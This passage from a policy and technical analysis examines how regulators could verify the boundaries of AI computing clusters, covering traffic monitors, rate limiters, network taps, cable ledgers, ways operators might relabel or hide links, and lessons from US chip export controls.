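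Sarbakysh and Moskvin accept traffic figures as evidence only if the monitoring software accounts for every link between servers and nobody has tampered with the figures. For stronger proof, they suggest using a TPM or a trusted execution environment (an isolated area of a processor). Such hardware can show that the approved program was running, which helps rule out tampering. It doesn't show that the program covers every link, a gap their own two-server prototype had. A program that monitors one network card can give correct figures for that card while missing all the traffic on the card beside it.

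Traffic counters also measure use, but a registration rule is based on capacity, so a 10 Tb/s link between two halls counts as joining them even when it is idle. Traffic figures are more useful when a verifier suspects that two groups connected by a narrow link are training one model together.

### Rate limiters

A rate limiter caps capacity as long as the operator can't change its setting. According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the engineering firm Amodo built a prototype in 2026 that uses DPUs to limit each tray's bandwidth. Because NVLink joins the trays in a rack, their limits add up, so a cap of 1 Gb/s per tray would allow 18 Gb/s out of a GB300 rack.

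AMD sells a suitable DPU that can sit in the network line and draw only its power from the server, with no driver or other software on the server. This keeps the server's software from changing the limit, but whoever manages the DPU over the network can presumably raise it, so the verifier would need to control the management keys and seal the device. NVIDIA's BlueField-4 supports up to 800 Gb/s of Ethernet or InfiniBand, as much as one GB300 accelerator has on the back-end, so a limiter of this kind could sit on either network.

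Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a company design brief, proposes a limiter at the edge of every rack. Each rack of 72 GPUs would get 1 Gb/s in each direction, averaged over a minute. A router would assign users' requests to racks at random, which makes it hard for one rack to send data to a specific other rack. Each side could build its own limiter, with the two placed in series, so that neither has to trust the other's device. A rack with this uplink and no back-end cables would meet both bandwidth limits of the counting test, with 1 Gb/s in total and 14 megabits per second (Mb/s) per accelerator.

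Whether 1 Gb/s is enough for inference depends partly on how the operator packages the text. Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, allows 250 bytes per token for services that send each token to the user in its own message. At the upper speed that Sarbakysh and Moskvin assume for DeepSeek-R1, a rack would exceed the cap of 125 MB/s:

72 accelerators × 10,000 tokens per second × 250 bytes = 180 MB/s

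A machine outside the rack could add the packaging, and then the rack would send out only about 1.4 MB/s.

The cap is also less restrictive than it appears for models that fit in one rack. Lucid Computing estimates that it would make training at least 350 times less efficient, but that estimate is for a model ten times the size of today's largest, which would need dozens of racks to hold one copy. An AI research tool generated these figures, and when Lucid published the brief, nobody had built the design or tried to defeat it. A model the size of DeepSeek-R1 fits in one rack, and combining its gradients at 1 Gb/s would take six hours. With DiLoCo and one exchange every 500 steps, training would take about 5.3 times as long as without a cap. If the operator could also compress the exchange a hundredfold, the cap would add only 4 percent to the training time. Lucid's racks would pass the counting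 test as separate clusters, so the rule's clause on joint use would have to cover such a run.

### Network taps

A network tap copies the traffic on a link without interrupting it. On optical fibre, a passive splitter can do this by diverting part of the light. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś et al., 2026) describes a device for the edge of a data center that hashes everything that enters or leaves. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the original data. If the verifier later asks about a particular hash, the operator must supply the matching data to a separate facility, which checks it against the declared work. The operator can also monitor the line that carries the hashes to confirm that nothing else goes out on it.

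Taps at the edge are cheap. Cankaya estimates that a site with 200,000 GPUs sends out about 600 Gb/s when it serves a language model. Even at a hundred times that rate, the parts for the taps would cost $885,000, about 0.01 percent of the price of a comparable data center. He estimates that taps would cost 0.3 to 0.5 percent of that price on the storage network and 0.2 to 1.5 percent on the optical parts of the back-end.

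Cankaya warns that an entire frontier training run could take place inside one of Google's large pods, where a tap placed between pods would not record it. NVLink inside a GB300 runs over copper, so a passive splitter can't copy its traffic. Cankaya expects tapping copper to require help from the makers of switches or signal repeaters and at least a year of preparation. Missing the traffic inside a scale-up domain matters little for a counting rule, because the domain counts as one group whatever it carries.

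The bigger limitation is that someone must ensure all traffic passes through the taps. Cankaya and colleagues assume physical monitoring of the building achieves this. Their design does not cover hidden communication devices or undeclared accelerators.

### Ports, cables and invoices

Physical checks start with the ports, because the hardware fixes their number. The trays of one GB300 rack have 234 network connections:

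| Network | Connections per rack | Total rate, Gb/s |
|---|---|---|
| Back-end, two per GPU | 144 | 57,600 |
| Front-end and storage, two per tray | 36 | 14,400 |
| Management, three per tray | 54 | 54 |

The operator can list the far end of each connection in a ledger, and an inspector can follow a cable to check the entry. Two connections may share one socket, so the ledger should list both sockets and connections.

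A fibre's capacity depends on the optical modules at its ends, which convert electrical signals into light. An inspector who counts fibres therefore has to look at the modules too, or assume that each fibre runs at the highest speed that equipment on the market can reach. A module reports its maker, serial number and type to its switch, but usually without a signature.

The inspector also has to open some of the servers, because an extra network card in a spare slot would add ports that the ledger doesn't list. Lucid Computing wants every GPU machine inspected at least once for undeclared network parts, especially wireless ones. After that, it would rely on cameras, special enclosures and random visits.

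Operators don't fully control purchase records, because suppliers keep their own copies of invoices. Suppose an operator declares 1,000 optical links, with a module at each end, and 200 spare modules. If suppliers' invoices show 2,600 modules, 400 are unaccounted for. Those could form 200 more links, which would carry 80 Tb/s in total at 400 Gb/s each. An inspector can use such records to decide where to look, but they don't show where the equipment is. The missing modules may be in another building or may have been scrapped, and the invoices omit anything the operator bought second-hand or from a supplier the verifier doesn't know about.

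### The completeness problem

None of this evidence rules out an undeclared link. Suppose the operator of the two halls declares a single 25 Gb/s link between them, and every device on that link signs a truthful report. The operator then runs a second fibre through another duct, from a spare switch port in one hall to a spare port in the other. This link carries 400 Gb/s, so the halls now fail the test, but the signed reports don't change and the verifier's file still shows a pass.

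Random inspections are a weak answer because a few links are enough. If an inspector checks a random share *f* of a hall's ports and recognizes any hidden link among them, the chance of finding at least one of *k* hidden links is:

1 − (1 − f)^k

| Hidden 400 Gb/s links | Time to exchange DeepSeek-R1's gradients | Share of ports to check for a 95 percent chance |
|---|---|---|
| 27 | 1 second | 10.5 percent |
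| 3 | 9 seconds | 63 percent |
| 1 | 27 seconds | 95 percent |

Accounting for every port on every accelerator host is better than sampling. Each host has a fixed number of ports, so the operator can sign a statement for each one, including the empty ones, and an inspector can test a claim such as "nothing is attached to port 17." This method finds any undeclared cable attached to an accelerator host, but it misses cables between two switches, like the one in the example, and storage servers that connect to both halls.

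The operator can extend the accounting to the switches. The verifier starts with one rack, lists the devices at the other ends of its cables, then lists the devices attached to those, and continues until no new device appears. If every device reports all its ports truthfully, the list is complete for links working at the time. However, the work grows quickly, since the largest networks have millions of links. A link that was off during the survey can also be on the next day.

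Inspecting the boundary is usually easier than inspecting the interior wiring. When the halls are in separate buildings, any cable between them has to leave a building, so the inspector can identify every cable where it passes through the wall, and the interior wiring matters much less. Two clusters inside one hall have no wall between them, so the operator would have to account for every switch port or put a physical barrier between the clusters.

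Encryption would make an undeclared link useless even if nobody found it. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* proposes that accelerators should encrypt everything they send, so that only accelerators with the right keys can read it. Whoever issues the keys then decides which accelerators can form a cluster. The H100 already has encryption hardware for its link to the server's processor, and the paper suggests that later chips might add it for NVLink. But the paper also notes that a few compromised devices could carry averaged gradients between two supposedly separate clusters. One GB300 tray might be enough. With two of its four back-end network cards connected to each hall, it could relay data at 1.6 Tb/s and transfer the gradients of DeepSeek-R1 in 6.7 seconds.

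When an operator claims that two buildings are separate, the most practical check today is a full inspection of the boundary combined with port accounting on the hosts, because neither needs new chips.

### A minimum evidence list for one rack

For a GB300 rack with its normal back-end cables, the list below shows what the rack contains and which network it belongs to.

| Evidence | Who produces it | Who signs it | What it leaves open |
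|---|---|---|---|
| Serial number and firmware report for each GPU, network card and NVLink switch | the devices | each device, if its model supports this | what the device is connected to |
| NVLink domain identifier and the 72 GPUs in the domain | the operator | the operator | whether the list is true |
| Ledger of the 234 connections, with the far end of each | the operator | the operator | extra network cards |
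| Port lists from the switches at the far ends | the switches | the operator, or the switch if its model supports this | links further up the network |
| Inspection of cables and of some opened trays | the verifier | the inspector | changes after the visit |
| Log of links that came up or went down since the last report | the switches | the operator | equipment missing from the ledger |

The serial numbers have to be the manufacturer's own so that a verifier can match them to invoices or to the manufacturers' certificates. NVIDIA lets its partners replace serial numbers with stable codes, which are enough to track a faulty part but can't be matched to those records.

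An operator who wants the rack to count separately from the rest of the hall must also prove the bottleneck, either with a sealed limiter on every cable that leaves the rack or by having no cables beyond the few that the bandwidth limits allow. An operator who accepts that the whole hall is one cluster doesn't need this proof, and the verifier could check only a sample of that operator's racks, because an error in one rack's ledger would hardly change the total.

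Some entries won't match, even at an honest site, because cards fail and technicians move cables. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* points out that a mismatch alone doesn't show its cause. If verifiers dismiss mismatches as faults, a cheating operator has less to fear, but if they treat every mismatch as a violation, false alarms will cause the agreement to fail. The essay recommends testing the system beforehand to learn which false alarms are typical. After that, repair records can help explain mismatches. NVIDIA already requires partners to keep tickets listing each repair's dates, machine identifier, part type and action taken. If a network card's serial number has changed and no ticket explains it, the verifier should ask to see the server.

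## Relabeled and repurposed links, and how a rule can answer them

An operator can redesign or reclassify its network so that a rule no longer applies, without hiding cables or falsifying reports. The clearest precedent comes from US export controls on AI chips, which for about a year used the speed of a chip's links as a criterion.

### The 600 GB/s threshold

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022) required a license to sell a chip to China if its connections, other than those to volatile memory, could carry at least 600 GB/s in total across both directions and its computing score was at least 4,800. The score is the chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the bit length of each operation, so an H100 scores 990 × 16 = 15,840.

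Because the rule covered only chips that met both conditions, a manufacturer could avoid it by missing either one, and NVIDIA slowed the links. The A800 kept the A100's speed for AI work but ran NVLink at 400 GB/s instead of 600. The H800 did the same for the H100, with NVLink cut from 900 GB/s to 400. According to Berkeley Lab's *U.S. Drops New Export Controls on the Chinese Semiconductor, Advanced Computing*, a second category with lighter controls covered any chip with either 8 trillion operations per second or 150 GB/s, so slower links alone would not have removed a chip from that category.

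DeepSeek trained its 671-billion-parameter V3 model on 2,048 H800s. Zhao and colleagues at DeepSeek describe how the company adapted. It avoided tensor parallelism in training, because that method depends most on NVLink. It also limited each token to experts in at most four servers. One copy of the token's data went to each of those servers over InfiniBand, and NVLink then passed it to the right accelerators. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* says this communication occupied 20 of the 132 cores in each accelerator. An H100 would presumably also need some cores for the same job.

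Commerce dropped the link criterion in October 2023. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) explains that some chips outside the 2022 limits offered "nearly comparable AI model training capability". A press release from the bureau cites public comments, recent technology and an analysis of the old rule's effect on national security. CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* calls the criterion "too easy to game", though that is the think tank's judgment, not Commerce's. Under the new rule, a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to require a license, so the H800 needed one however slow its links were.

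The 2023 document contradicts itself on the transfer rate. In reply to a comment, BIS says it is keeping the rate, but the revised criteria contain only the computing score and performance per unit of chip area. An exporter who relied on the reply would have applied a test that had been removed.

US export controls later covered link speed again, this time by reference to a named chip. Fortune (2025) describes the H20 as NVIDIA's latest attempt at a chip that complied with US law. NVIDIA (2025) reported in a filing that in April 2025 the government began requiring a license for the H20 and for any other chip that matched its memory bandwidth, its interconnect bandwidth or a combination of the two. The government's stated concern was that buyers might put the chips in a supercomputer. NVIDIA wrote off $5.5 billion in GPUs as a result, according to Tom's Hardware (2025). Tying the limit to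 a named product catches close substitutes, but a manufacturer can't easily tell which "combination" would match it.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) uses link speed only as evidence. For a sale to China to qualify for case-by-case review, the chip must fall within limits on computing score and memory bandwidth. Applicants must also report interconnect bandwidth and explain any change in the chip's specifications since its launch. An independent US laboratory then tests a sample it chooses itself.

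### What the case shows about cluster rules

Manufacturers will design to a published threshold, which does harm only if equipment just below the threshold still serves the purpose the rule is meant to restrict. The H800 was such a product, with NVLink that carried 200 GB/s (1,600 Gb/s) in each direction, four times the rate of its 400 Gb/s back-end port. A limit of 100 Gb/s on all traffic between two halls is different, because at that rate even twenty halls gain nothing from training together by the ordinary method. An operator who builds a 99 Gb/s connection to stay under the limit therefore fulfills the rule's purpose, unless the halls use a method such as DiLoCo, in which case the clause on joint use applies.

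The 2022 link criterion measured each chip's own connections, not the network that joins thousands of chips. The rule separately restricted items for supercomputers in China, but it defined a supercomputer by its computing speed within a given volume of space. Neither test measured the bandwidth of DeepSeek's InfiniBand network, so the case doesn't show that network tests fail to identify clusters. If that network was non-blocking, half of the accelerators could send the other half 1,024 × 400 Gb/s, or about 410 Tb/s. That is about 4,100 times the 100 Gb/s limit, so a cut-bandwidth test would have counted the accelerators as one cluster.

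It isn't evidence about false declarations either, since NVIDIA sold the chips openly with their real specifications. DeepSeek did not publish the same training run on H100s, so nobody can tell from its papers how much the slower links slowed training.

### A back-end fabric under another name

An operator might declare a back-end fabric as a storage or front-end network. This can be an honest description, because some networks carry both gradients and files, and staff may keep using the name the equipment was bought under. Even so, any test that exempts networks by name would wrongly exempt that fabric.

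The clearest sign of a relabeled network is capacity far beyond what its declared purpose needs. NVIDIA promises up to 320 Gb/s of storage traffic for each GB300 tray, while the tray's back-end ports total 3,200 Gb/s. A "storage network" with ten times the bandwidth that storage can use, or with a port for every accelerator, probably has another function. Checking what the cables connect to also helps, because a storage network needs storage servers and a back-end fabric can work without them.

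If the rule counts links by capability, relabeling a link does not exempt it. The clause could read: "A link counts if it can carry data between accelerators in different scale-up domains, directly or through other equipment, whatever its name or declared purpose." The management network would keep its narrow exemption.

This clause also covers genuine storage networks, whose operators must document a bottleneck if they want two groups counted separately. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) accepted a similar burden in 2023, when a company asked it to confirm that storage and networking devices could be present in a facility without being "used" for a restricted purpose. BIS replied that it takes an expansive view of what counts. BIS itself had trouble with category names. In one reply, it says that standalone storage is not a component of a computer, and in the next sentence it treats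 certain standalone storage as a "component" under its supercomputer controls.

### One fabric declared as several planes or pods

Operators split a fabric into planes for reliability and into pods to keep customers or projects apart. Planes are parallel networks that reach the same accelerators, while pods contain different accelerators, so a rule needs to address each separately.

A test that follows cables from switch to switch will miss that separate planes form one network. The same accelerator serial numbers appearing in both planes reveal the connection. The clause already proposed for dual-plane wiring is sufficient because it treats such planes as one network, and it places almost no burden on an honest operator.

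An operator can evade the capacity threshold by declaring one cluster as several smaller pods. The invented two-hall site has 23,040 GPUs and reaches 1.15 × 10^20 operations per second at 8 bits. If the operator declares it as four pods of 5,760 GPUs, each reaches only about 2.9 × 10^19. An inspector should check whether the pods share upper switches or storage, and whether a scheduler can place one job across several of them. The inspector should also ask about pods that all fall slightly below the threshold, though equal sizes may only reflect a standard building plan.

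Export rules address the same problem in chips. BIS added a test of performance per unit of chip area partly to stop buyers from replacing one restricted chip with several smaller ones. Export Compliance Daily quotes an official who called such substitutions "chiplet workarounds". An equivalent clause for clusters would count all pods under common control together unless the operator proves a physical bottleneck between them.

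"Control" should mean the power to assign jobs or change network settings, and it should include affiliated companies. Otherwise an operator could put each pod in its own subsidiary to avoid having them counted together. If the definition also covered landlords, it would count the machines of unrelated companies renting space in one building as one cluster. Even with a good definition, the clause is expensive for an operator who separates customers only in software, because proving separation would require different wiring.

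### Bandwidth that a change of settings can restore

In the other three changes, the operator leaves fast equipment in place and declares only part of what it can do. In each example below, the operator declares 100 Gb/s between two halls, which just meets the limit on total bandwidth.

| Connection between the halls | Bandwidth after a change of settings | Time to exchange DeepSeek-R1's gradients, before and after |
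|---|---|---|
| A merged 10 Tb/s network with 1 percent allotted to accelerators | 10 Tb/s | 107 s, 1.1 s |
| Four 400 Gb/s ports set to 25 Gb/s each | 1.6 Tb/s | 107 s, 6.7 s |
| One 100 Gb/s link in use and 27 inactive links of 400 Gb/s | 10.9 Tb/s | 107 s, 1 s |

In all three, the restored connection is fast enough for the two halls together to train this model faster than one hall could alone.

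Operators merge back-end, storage and front-end traffic mainly to save money on switches. Merging defeats both an exemption for storage traffic and a cut-bandwidth test that accepts the operator's own division of the capacity. The sign of a merged network is that accelerators, storage servers and outside routers all connect to the same switches, with only virtual networks or priority settings separating their traffic.

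The rule should count a shared network at its full physical bandwidth, with no exemption for carrying a particular kind of traffic. This penalizes cheap designs, because a company that runs finished models over a single network would have to buy more switches before it could declare two groups. The Bureau of Industry and Security faced a comparable complaint in 2023, when a commenter asked it to exempt computers that contain a single restricted chip if the manufacturer did not intend to evade the rule. The bureau refused, because companies could otherwise get around the chip controls by building the chips into larger products.

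**Slow ports.** An operator may run a port below its maximum speed because the equipment at the other end is older. Some operators split one fast port into several slower links so they can use fewer layers of switches, as the MRC protocol allows. Either practice can put links below a per-link speed threshold. An inspector can compare the configured speed with the maximum speed listed for the part number, and look for many parallel links that each run just below the limit.

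The 2022 export rule assumed that a chip's transfer rate was the highest value the manufacturer claimed in a manual or brochure. A cluster rule can rate ports the same way and add up all the parallel links between two groups. This would stop an operator from declaring a 400 Gb/s port as a 25 Gb/s port. It would not catch hardware whose published maximum really is lower, which is why the export rule didn't stop the H800.

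A port's maximum rating greatly overstates the speed of some connections. For example, a port that could run at 800 Gb/s may hold an optical module that can't exceed 100 Gb/s. The rule could allow the lower figure if an inspector has sealed the module in place, since a technician could otherwise replace it with a faster one between visits.

**Inactive links.** Operators routinely install spare links for future growth or to replace links that fail, and they switch links off during repairs. A test based on traffic, or on which links are working during a survey, misses all of these. Cables and optical modules in ports that the switch software has disabled are signs of inactive links. Optical circuit switches need particular attention because they can connect two halls without anyone moving a fibre.

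The 2022 text is a useful model here too, because it covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the listed transfer rate. A similar clause for networks could count any link that the operator can activate without installing equipment. To exclude a spare link, an operator would have to remove its modules or disconnect the cable, and the link could then no longer serve as a quick replacement.

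An operator can easily put a removed module back, so the rule also needs to require notice before reconfiguration. Under the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, governments must update their registers at least every 90 days. The two halls could complete a run of 10^26 operations in about 25 days, so an operator could reconnect them, train a model and disconnect them again between two updates. In 2023, a commenter gave the Bureau of Industry and Security a similar warning that an operator could quietly upgrade a computer past the supercomputer threshold after the exporter had collected its certificates. The bureau answered that exporters should assess the information they receive in the normal course of business, but that information would reveal little about whether a cable had been reconnected.

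A newer export rule comes closer to what is needed. BIS released it on 16 November 2026 to stop Chinese companies, among others, from renting large amounts of AI computing power abroad. According to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a foreign data center must obtain authorization before putting covered chips to a restricted use, even if the original sale needed none. The seller must tell the buyer about this duty.

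Operators should have to give notice only of a change that raises the bandwidth between separately declared groups above either limit. Requiring notice of every repair would be unworkable, since links in the largest networks fail and recover within minutes. An operator with one narrow connection between two halls would seldom make a change that requires notice. The rule could let operators restore service after an emergency and report within a day, provided they also report when they turn off the extra link.

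### Limits built into the hardware

All these clauses depend on a verifier learning of a change or an operator reporting it, whereas a hardware limit could prevent the change. Sarbakysh and Moskvin trace the idea to Kulp and colleagues at the research organization RAND, who in 2024 proposed a "fixed set", a small group of chips that have fast links to one another but can't easily be networked with other chips. The RAND paper addressed a question Commerce had also raised when it asked for technical solutions that would let it exempt some chips from export controls, a request the Future of Life Institute welcomed in its comment.

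A fixed set keeps the links inside the group fast and restricts whatever leaves it. The H800 instead had slower NVLink to its nearest neighbours, but DeepSeek could still combine 2,048 H800s. An operator couldn't move a fixed set's boundary by renaming a network or reactivating a link. If the limit covered every port, a verifier could accept the set as a separate group without tracing the switches beyond it.

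The set's size limit is hard to choose. A limit of 72 accelerators would rule out the groups of 144 that DeepSeek has used to serve its models, but a set large enough for one of Google's 9,600-chip pods could reach the 10^20 threshold by itself. Accelerators also break, so someone must have the authority to admit replacements, and whoever holds that authority could also enlarge the set.

Later assessments support the principle more than any particular version of it. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call interconnect limits promising after their test on four GPUs. They estimate that engineers could deploy simple monitors and limiters in a couple of person-weeks, and the reports would reveal traffic volumes but no content. The estimate covers software on the operator's own machines, which lacks the main advantage of a fixed set. Some of the weaknesses they list would also affect a hardware limit. Such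 a limit wouldn't prevent a small training run inside the set, and an operator could use a channel that the limiter doesn't cover or accept a slower run.

They also suggest that the two sides start from a default of 1 to 10 Mb/s between servers and negotiate a higher limit if the operator's inference needs it. An operator could then use an unusually demanding service to justify a higher limit that also makes training easier. An adjustable cap, such as the one in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, which Kulp co-wrote, suits inference better but raises again the question of who controls the setting. Accelerators already in use would need a sealed limiter outside the chip.

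### An anti-avoidance clause and the objection from ordinary clouds

Operators may find arrangements that no specific clause describes, such as having another company own the link between two halls and run its switches. An anti-avoidance clause would let the agency count groups together if the operator arranged them mainly to escape the rule and they could still train together.

Purpose is hard to prove, and a clause based on purpose alone would punish lawful compliance. The rule encourages operators to replace a fast connection with a 25 Gb/s link so that two halls are counted separately, and that is also a purpose. The clause should therefore exempt any physical bottleneck that meets both bandwidth limits. The agency's decision should apply only from the day it notifies operators, so that they have fair warning. The November 2026 export rule similarly lets BIS impose a license requirement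 by informing a party that certain items present an unacceptable risk.

Broad clauses also strengthen the earlier objection that a cloud company would have to declare most of its accelerators as one cluster. Cloud companies ordinarily share networks among many uses, keep spare links and run ports below their maximum speed, so nearly every clause above would apply to them.

The November rule is open to the same objection. It adds up computing power across "linked data centers", which Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) says include sites that balance workloads or replicate data as a unified whole. Many clouds do both. Neither Katten nor the National Law Review mentions a minimum speed for the connection. But the rule counts only computing power provided to companies from China and other restricted countries, and it requires a license only above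 a total score of 12 million, or about 750 H100s according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). A cloud company without such customers can have any number of linked sites and stay below the threshold.

A rule for registering clusters has no customer test to narrow it, so the best reply to the objection is the split already suggested for front-end links. The rule would use the merged total only for registration and base burdensome duties on each back-end fabric. A cloud company would then file a larger declaration, but having a fast storage network wouldn't force it to accept permanent inspectors.

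Two narrower alternatives are weaker. The November rule exempts "commercial recommender systems", such as those of online retailers. An exemption by use makes sense in a rule about who uses the chips, but a cluster built for recommendations may also be able to train a language model. The older definition of a supercomputer from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would exclude most clouds based on where their computers are. It requires a certain computing speed within 41,600 cubic feet, and BIS explained in 2023 that computers connected over long distances through the internet don't qualify. A cluster rule with a similar limit would miss training spread across campuses.

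The reply to the cloud companies holds only while registration imposes little burden. If a legislature later based a tax or licensing duty on the merged total, that tax or duty would apply to capacity that the company's customers use for unrelated work. The statute should therefore state whether each duty depends on the merged total or on a single back-end fabric.
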